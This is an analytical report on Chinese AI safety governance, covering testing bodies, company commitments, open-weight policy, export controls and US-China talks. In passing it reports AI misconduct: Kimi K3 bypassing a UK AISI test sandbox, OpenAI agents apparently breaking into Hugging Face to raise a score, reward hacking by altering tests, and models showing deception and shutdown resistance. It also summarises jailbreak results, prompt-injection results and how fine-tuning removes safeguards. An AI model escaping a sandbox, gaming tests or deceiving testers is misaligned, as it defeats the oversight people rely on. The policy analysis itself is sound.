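### The charge that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front

Much of the evidence supports this charge. CnAISDA launched in Paris, wrote its website for foreign readers and has held its main events at international gatherings. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main function is to represent China abroad. They think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in global discussions. They also note that the arrangement avoids binding requirements that could slow Chinese developers.

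CnAISDA is better described as a diplomatic platform than as a "front", which unfairly implies that the people involved are only pretending to care about safety. The people who run it would like it to do more than diplomacy, but the government hasn't yet given them the means. In 2024 Yao told an audience in Shanghai that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI, an inconvenient message for a government promoting the technology. Members have also done technical work that a purely diplomatic body wouldn't need.

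### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new international organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding that organisation, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026. CnAISDA held its closed-door evening event two days later and announced that it would keep "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes, so the new organisation hadn't replaced it by then.

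The new organisation brings governments together, while CnAISDA connects research institutions. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names neither the United States nor Britain among the founding members, and China still needs a way to talk to the researchers who test American and British models.

But Geopolitechs may have been right about political attention. In his speech at the 2026 conference, Xi called the new organisation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). CnAISDA, which had hosted one of the conference's main sessions a year earlier, met in the evening behind closed doors.

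## Frontier models: tests, company commitments and open weights

China's testing bodies have no known right to examine an unreleased model, so the safety of the country's strongest models depends largely on their developers. Many have promised to test for serious risks, and in 2026 several reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But tests by Chinese and Western institutes have found weak safeguards, and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove the safeguards.

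### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT organised through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models and services before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams and "alignment checks". They also promised to set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

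The promise to test before release adds little for a public chatbot, because registration already requires a safety assessment. Continuous red-teaming goes beyond what the law requires. Five more companies signed an updated version of the commitments in July 2025, which calls for stronger assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is loose enough to cover much else.

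The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific than the Chinese ones. Sixteen companies signed them at an international AI summit, including one from China, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The Chinese commitments have no equivalent promise, so a company could find that its model helps people attack power grids, record the result, and release the model without clearly violating them.

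Neither set of promises is enforceable, and a company can drop a threshold that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. If the threshold was published, outsiders can at least see that it was dropped. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities, but it didn't publish the results. The tests may well have influenced its decisions, but nobody outside the company can check.

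### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI offered Chinese developers a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework, which is separate from TC260's document, sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Its thresholds are either yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, or red lines, which mark unacceptable risks.

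Suppose a company is developing a model that is good at biology. Under the framework, it would go through these steps:

1. Before training, it predicts the model's abilities from the way earlier models improved with size and computing power.
2. Before release, it tests what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues mention two sets of questions for this, WMDP-Bio, on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, on practical laboratory research.
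3. If the results approach a yellow line, the company strengthens its safeguards and adds oversight before going any further.
4. If the model crosses a red line, for example by "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", the company may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.
5. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model.

Connecting the second step to the fourth is the hard part, because the red line concerns what people could do with the model's help, while the questions measure what the model knows. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could grow a pathogen with its help, and a developer eager to launch could use that uncertainty to argue that its model hasn't crossed the red line.

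The framework is meant as an example that developers can choose to follow. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied it to 18 models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow lines. Those results are more than a year old, and several of the models discussed below are much more capable than the ones tested.

### Tests of coding models

In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI (2026). The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Concordia AI reports the main results on misuse.

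| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts try to obtain attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Advanced prompts try to defeat the safeguards | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Users ask for existing code to be rewritten for malicious purposes | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |

The registration test would miss these weaknesses. A model could write attack code for a third of the non-experts who asked and still pass.

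Working attack code doesn't guarantee a successful attack, so researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions built PACEbench, a harder test with several connected computers, uncertain targets and real defences. The seven frontier models tested could exploit some individual weaknesses but did much worse against whole networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. By the following October, the security firm CrowdStrike was reporting that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

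CAICT's tests are also a limited form of supervision. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of the reported results, so customers can't easily avoid the worst models. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Voluntary registration attracts companies that expect to do well and lets a developer with a dangerous model stay away.

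CAICT's priorities also differ from those of Western testers. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss CBRN weapons, which CAICT's president had called important. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

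### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks Chinese and Western models over time. It uses benchmarks to score what a model can do in dangerous fields and how well its safeguards work, then combines the two scores into a risk index. The index can therefore rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that companies know how to train a model to refuse a request for malware, and their customers and regulators want them to. Training a model not to deceive its testers is harder, and no Chinese rule in force requires it.

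Concordia AI reported in its next update, in August, that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, so new tests or a new scoring method may explain part of the increase. The indices are more useful for comparing models tested in the same way than for measuring how much more dangerous AI became between May and August.

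### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American testing institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, so it would be useful for others to repeat the tests, but results from China's CAICT are consistent with its findings.

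By 2026 the concern had shifted to how capable Chinese models were becoming. The American and British governments jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July. They found it roughly equal to the American frontier of six months earlier, according to Lawfare. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) covers a separate UK AISI study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap was larger in some tests than on narrow cyber tasks, which Clark takes as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than the best closed ones. UK AISI nevertheless warned that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before today's frontier cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards.

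If Kimi K3 is six months behind American models, it is level with those of January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would reach Mythos's level around October. Given UK AISI's results, they will probably take longer to match it at complex cyberattacks, but regulators would be unwise to assume that this will take years.

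In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 also bypassed a sandbox that UK AISI was using to test it, according to The Standard. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* adds that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites, which makes the incident less serious than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

### How Chinese developers compare

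The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai got grades in the D range, as did Meta and xAI. Grades therefore differed about as much among American companies as between the leading American companies and the Chinese ones. Companies get credit for published policies and test results, so those that do safety work without disclosing it get lower grades.

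*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations at the World AI Conference, reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, and they gave little attention to CBRN misuse. Developers already found the rules burdensome. If they mainly do what regulators require, they may do little about frontier risks, which the registration test does not cover.

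Some people at the conference blamed American chip controls, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. The argument suits companies that want more chips, but it isn't absurd, since chips used to test a model could otherwise be used to train the next one or serve customers.

### What changed in 2026

Companies were improving their practices by then, at least on cyberattacks. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. According to Ding and Anderson, the company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Anthropic similarly gave defenders a head start with Mythos, but Z.ai then let everyone download its model.

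Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so nobody outside the company can modify the full version.

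Reducing an ability is a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, especially for open weights. A model that refuses to write an exploit still has the ability to write one, and someone with a copy can train it to stop refusing. If the developer has removed the ability, the attacker has to restore it, which takes more data and skill. But finding a weakness to repair it requires much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Ding and Anderson report that the new models are also better at defence, so the companies seem to believe they can separate defensive skills from offensive ones.

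There is less evidence on loss of control. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering the test. This is relevant to loss of control because OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to get a better score. Concordia AI also reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. Its importance will depend on whether it can delay a launch that the rest of the company wants.

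Ding and Anderson connect the cyber limits to a government proposal in October to ban exports of AI attack tools. That may explain the November releases, but Z.ai acted in August. Its managers could have expected restrictions by then. According to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the commerce ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, with options as severe as barring public release. But laboratory leaders told Graylin that month that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision. The companies may have had safety, regulatory and commercial reasons for the same choice.

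### Why Beijing favours open weights

Chinese developers turned to open weights partly because they were behind. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins with two shocks in late 2022, the American controls on advanced chips and the launch of ChatGPT a month later. A company that lacks the computing power to serve millions of users can publish its model and let others run it. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American. It still planned to release the full weights that month, which would let other organisations host the model.

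The government also benefits from open releases. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, powerful and downloadable models support China's diplomacy and its attempt to set international rules. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they help build a market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Xi put openness at the centre of his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference. A ban on open releases would therefore damage his foreign policy as well as the companies.

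Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have judged the models not dangerous enough yet, or there may have been no agency that tested them thoroughly enough to know, because the testing bodies have little authority.

### Removing the safeguards

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters users' prompts and the model's answers, and can close the account of anyone who keeps asking about nerve agents. It can also withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

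The only safeguards that come with a downloaded open-weight model are those trained into its parameters. The user decides whether to run any filters, and the developer has no account to close. The user can also change how the model refuses requests by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, on examples in which it complies. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 that found a quick and easy way to remove the safeguards of open-weight models.

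Nobody can recall the copies either, so the decision to release is the last one the developer controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing that decision on a risk assessment, with tiers instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Developers would open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. Under such a system, anyone could download a small translation model, while a model that can find new weaknesses in banking software might go only to approved researchers.

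Beijing may be moving towards something similar, though it has not yet imposed any such requirements. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the government may introduce "tiered governance" for open models. Graylin and colleagues expect it to keep exploring risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and see little incentive for a blanket ban while that balance holds.

### The defensive argument

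Supporters of open weights point out that defenders need powerful models too. Their best example is Hugging Face, which used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in at the company after more restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Standard. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what the attackers did, and a cautious model may refuse to help because the request looks like an attack.

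Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped contain the incident. Hugging Face's own account, as The Standard reports it, supports the narrower claim that the model helped with the forensic work. That help was still valuable, and it shows that tight safeguards can leave the victim worse equipped than the attacker.

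Z.ai or an American company could have helped Hugging Face's security team without releasing weights to everyone, by giving it special access to a less restricted model, as Anthropic did for selected organisations with Mythos. With open weights, a small hospital in Indonesia doesn't have to persuade a foreign company that it deserves access. But hospitals can take months to repair their systems, while an attacker needs only one unfixed weakness. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was a reasonable compromise, provided the organisations it warned had enough time to act.

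### The October 2026 export controls

China's strongest measure on frontier models was a trade policy, the draft export controls of October 2026. Exporters already have to state the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and its expected value on a registration form, according to MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

Six of the 23 AI items would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The banned technologies listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) include AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance agents used in such systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of information.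 AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, if a model meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk examines each of them:

- **Computing power.** Training took at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law. No released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that amount.
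- **Size.** The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. This threshold suits China better because many of its models use only a small part of their network for each task, so the computing power spent on training understates their ability. But a company could stay just below 2 trillion.
- **Global leadership.** The model ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, training efficiency, safety or other qualities. A modest model with unusually good safeguards might therefore need a licence because of them.

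These are the first thresholds in the Chinese measures covered here that depend on a model's characteristics, whether or not the public can use it. They improve coverage because they could apply to a model that the registration rules would miss, such as one that a company had kept for internal use and now wanted to sell to a foreign buyer.

The rules would treat open weights much more leniently. In questions and answers reprinted by IT之家, the commerce ministry explains how the rules would apply to different ways of taking a model abroad. For a model above one of the thresholds, they would have the following effects.

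| Way of making the model available abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Use through an API, app or website | No control on the model technology |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

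An automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it reports the transfer. The arrangement makes sense as industrial policy, since it protects valuable technology from foreign buyers and keeps China's models popular. As a safety measure it is nearly backwards, because a company could publish a model's weights to everyone, including criminals, more easily than it could supply them to a foreign bank. The bank would have to wait for a licence to get the model on its own servers, even though the Chinese company knows who the bank is and can write conditions into the contract.

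The ban on malicious-code technology could close part of that gap. If officials decide that it covers general-purpose models that can write adaptive malware, the easier procedure for open-source releases shouldn't apply to those models. Companies seem to take this possibility seriously, which would explain why they have been cutting cyber functions. The ban wouldn't cover a model that deceives its testers, and it would do little about one that helps someone make a pathogen, since the draft's separate items on pathogens concern biomedical technology.

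Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the proposed easing for open-source releases as an exemption already in force. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the list of controlled technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled. ChinaTalk suspects that a question on the form about exports without a contract refers to open-source releases, so a laboratory about to publish a very large model has to decide for itself whether to register first.

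Concordia AI doesn't expect the controls to end open weights, and the proposed automatic licences support that view. CNAS sees a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. Both could be right, because the controls give officials a reason to review the strongest models before export, even if they approve nearly all of them. Reducing the danger would require testing those models for serious risks before licensing them, which the ministry hasn't proposed.

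## What Chinese officials say about catastrophic risk, and what they ask for abroad

Although the draft export controls require no tests for catastrophic risks, Chinese leaders have begun to discuss those risks in public. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that with AI advancing so fast, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Such speeches guide ministries but do not bind companies. Chinese diplomats use the same language abroad, where China now has an action plan, a new international organisation and a dialogue with the United States.

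### Who has named loss of control

The table lists the main statements by the authority of the speaker.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Wording | Names loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | July 2024, Third Plenum decision | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | No |
| Xi Jinping | April 2025, Politburo study session | Technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response | No |
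| Xi Jinping | July 2026, World AI Conference | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Yes |
| Premier Li Qiang | June 2026, Summer Davos in Dalian | Humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delay regulation | Yes |
| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | January 2025, World Economic Forum in Davos | "reckless competition among countries" | No |
| State Security Minister Chen Yixin | 2025, essay | Technologies must be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" | Only through the slogan |
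| CAC | September 2026 | "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (Concordia AI's summary) | Yes |
| Foreign Ministry | 26 September 2026, after the Washington summit | "discuss in-depth and seek consensus" | No |

This report quotes Xi's 2026 speech and Ding from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research group, had a reason to pick the most encouraging statements because it wants governments to jointly halt the development of superintelligent AI. Xi's and Ding's words are on the record, but Li's are less certain because they come from OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage.

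The Third Plenum decision has the most authority and the vaguest wording. Xi's speeches are more informative when read together. In July 2026 he repeated the three mechanisms he had listed in April 2025 almost unchanged, along with a call for laws and regulations, but the danger he was willing to name had changed. No premier had attended the conference before Li spoke there in 2024. Li spoke again in 2025, and Xi attended for the first time in 2026.

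Ding warned that unchecked competition between states would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everybody ignores, and called for rules under the United Nations. Chen wrote that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power. *AI Safety in China #20* interprets his use of "controllable" as concern about loss of control. That is a generous reading, because Chinese leaders have long used the word as a slogan for technological independence.

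The CAC ranks well below Xi, but its view may matter more because it writes the rules. Wang Lihong spoke for the agency on 1 September 2026, and nine days later Concordia AI published a newsletter headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The mention of biological risk is notable because the CAC's own registration test doesn't cover it.

The central government has been selective about which weapons risks it links to AI. Concordia AI points to an arms control white paper of November 2025, in which the State Council's information office called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an increasingly prominent risk. The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't discuss risks from AI. The office may have mentioned chemicals simply to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

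### CAICT's lower ranking

The warnings seem less urgent when compared with CAICT's November 2025 safety report, which ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. The report recognised loss of control but gave it only a "medium-low" priority, behind other risks.

| Priority | Type of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms that current systems already cause | Severe and likely |
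| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Likely, with mature technology, but less severe |
| Medium-low | AI that becomes self-aware or escapes control | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited reach | Little threat yet |

An ordinary calculation of expected losses can produce the same order. Suppose data leaks happen 50 times a year and cost 10 million yuan each, or 500 million yuan in total. If a loss-of-control disaster would cost 1 trillion yuan and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected annual cost is 100 million yuan, so the leaks come first. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 1 billion yuan and the order reverses. These numbers are invented, but the order depends heavily on the probability of disaster, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

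CAICT's method also comes close to counting the technology's immaturity twice. Loss of control seems unlikely in the near term largely because the technology is immature, and the method then lowers the risk's priority again for the same reason. CAICT partly makes up for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking may already be out of date. CAICT published it before Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, and ten months before version 3.0 of the Framework listed deception and resistance to shutdown among the faults of existing models. CAICT's own method should now give a higher score for likelihood and maturity because of that evidence.

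CAICT's testing still reflected other priorities in 2025. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group checked the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk".

### The Action Plan and the United Nations

China's main proposal to other countries is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Several of its 13 proposals concern safety. Countries would assess risks, share information about threats and recognise each other's safety tests on common platforms. They would also trace misuse, write safety guidelines for open-source communities and spend more on research into how models work.

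Much of the plan would suit a British or American safety institute. Concordia AI doubts that it will have much practical effect, because it came from the conference rather than the central government, and no ministry is publicly responsible for carrying it out. But the Foreign Ministry published it on its website, so Beijing clearly endorses it.

The plan gives the United Nations the central role, supporting a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN dialogue on governance. It also urges international standards bodies to work faster. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for discussions on an international AI institution within the UN framework.

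The principled argument for this preference is that a model that helps someone make a virus threatens countries that had no say in its release, and only a small group of governments takes part in joint testing of frontier models. The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report made this argument and proposed an international emergency procedure that could suspend dangerous experiments and halt a model's deployment. The proposal came from experts, not from a government.

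The preference for the UN also suits China politically. China has many partners in the General Assembly, but it was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. A UN process is also slow and unlikely to impose inspections on Chinese companies soon. Beijing can sincerely believe that every country deserves a voice and also know that this arrangement benefits China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

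At the same conference in July 2025, Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and agreed that it would be an independent intergovernmental body, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*.

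Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on an entertainment site, lists all the founders:

- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
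- **Europe:** Belarus, Russia and Serbia.
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

The 29 founding countries include no EU member, and India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States are also absent. China is the only founder with companies near the frontier of general-purpose AI, so a safety agreement among the founders would bind almost no leading developers unless it bound Chinese ones.

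The WAICO agreement commits the organization to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the published summaries mention no tests, danger thresholds or inspections. Official media gave three goals for the proposal in 2025. Two were about spreading AI's benefits and closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and the third was coordinated governance.

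Xi's most specific offer at the 2026 conference fitted those goals. He announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The offer is useful to governments with few AI engineers. So far WAICO is mainly a development organisation with a safety clause, but it could later help such governments test the models they import.

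Beijing's creation of WAICO seems at odds with its wish to have the UN in charge. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, rather than treating it as a rival. His support gives WAICO respectability that Beijing could not have given it alone.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States, whose cooperation matters most for frontier AI, is outside WAICO, so China also has to deal with it directly. Experts from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the talks with helping to bring about the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

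A former Biden administration official, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recalls that Beijing's initial response to the idea of talks was "essentially a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. He thinks Beijing changed its mind when it realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

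The Geneva talks produced no programme of work. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander link the stalled talks to the people each side sent, and recommend that both governments pair senior officials with technical experts. Both governments had signalled that a second round was likely after the US national security adviser visited China in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, but it didn't happen. In November 2024 Xi and Biden did agree that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

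Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as a two-year freeze. On 19 May, the Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that AI had received little attention at the summit, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named the planned AI talks as one of its three most important achievements.

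When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer nevertheless said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Greer was arguably right about substance, since neither side had said what counted as an incident, what it would disclose or when the channel would open.

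The two governments have described the same meetings differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | An AI "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, with talks in four to eight weeks | A "constructive" exchange and an agreement to start a dialogue, with no agenda or date |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with both leaders agreeing to use that term | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits; Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
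| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI | Both sides pledge more cooperation on AI; Xi wants it kept under human control |

The disagreement over the name "super intelligence" is mostly harmless. The White House announcement presented the term as a shared choice, while China's Foreign Ministry politely avoided adopting it in its reply, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference over the agenda in May matters more. Washington wanted to stop terrorists and criminals from getting dangerous models, which raises awkward questions about China's open-weight models. Beijing named no topic and so conceded nothing on that point.

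By November the United States was describing the talks more broadly. Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Public accounts don't make clear whether the round of talks due that month was held separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. There, Xi again asked for safety coordination, while Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific gathering that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

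### What an incident channel would need

If an AI agent being tested at a company in Hangzhou escaped and broke into a hospital network in Ohio, American investigators who traced the attack to China might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an act of the Chinese state. A prompt, credible message from Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants a communication channel for the same reason, warning that one country could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack.

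Beijing can only send that message if it knows about the escape. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. China's generative-AI measures do not clearly require the Hangzhou company to report problems with an unreleased model. The United States has state laws on incident reporting but no federal requirement. An Asia Society briefing warned that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

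A bilateral channel also leaves out third countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australian officials. This is one argument for China's UN proposals, whatever its motives.

### Conviction, standing or leverage

Some of the concern is probably sincere. China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed to be able to stop it at critical moments. China signed the Bletchley Declaration that November. The United States was then leading the discussion of AI safety, so an American withdrawal can't explain why Chinese officials began to talk this way. The Third Plenum clause and the national emergency plan were also domestic policy, which would do little to impress foreigners.

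Chinese security experts have their own reasons to worry about losing control of AI, because Chinese hospitals and banks would be as exposed to a runaway agent as American ones. Before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a respected foreign policy think tank, argued that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises.

But sincere concern hasn't led to action that requires sacrifice. The registration test leaves out loss of control, the agent policy has no penalties, and CAICT put the danger near the bottom of its list. Officials may believe that the risk is real but that dealing with it can wait, which is roughly what CAICT wrote.

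China's bid for international standing explains the timing better. Trump's administration began by dismissing AI safety, and China launched its Action Plan and proposed WAICO in July 2025, about six months after he returned to office. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use and who sets global AI rules. On this reading, warning about AI makes China look responsible, while offering training places and cheap open models wins it partners.

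China's desire for international standing doesn't explain well why Xi mentions loss of control, though. A government in Zambia or Laos is more likely to care about access to computing power than about models that resist shutdown, and Xi could have won these partners by talking about development alone. These remarks seem aimed more at Washington, at the scientists who advise governments, or at his own officials.

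Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspects Beijing of using AI safety as a bargaining tactic. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. There is evidence that Beijing connects AI safety with export controls. Its objections to the controls helped to delay the first talks, and version 3.0 of the Framework lists such controls as a safety risk. In the speech where he warned about loss of control, Xi also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI.

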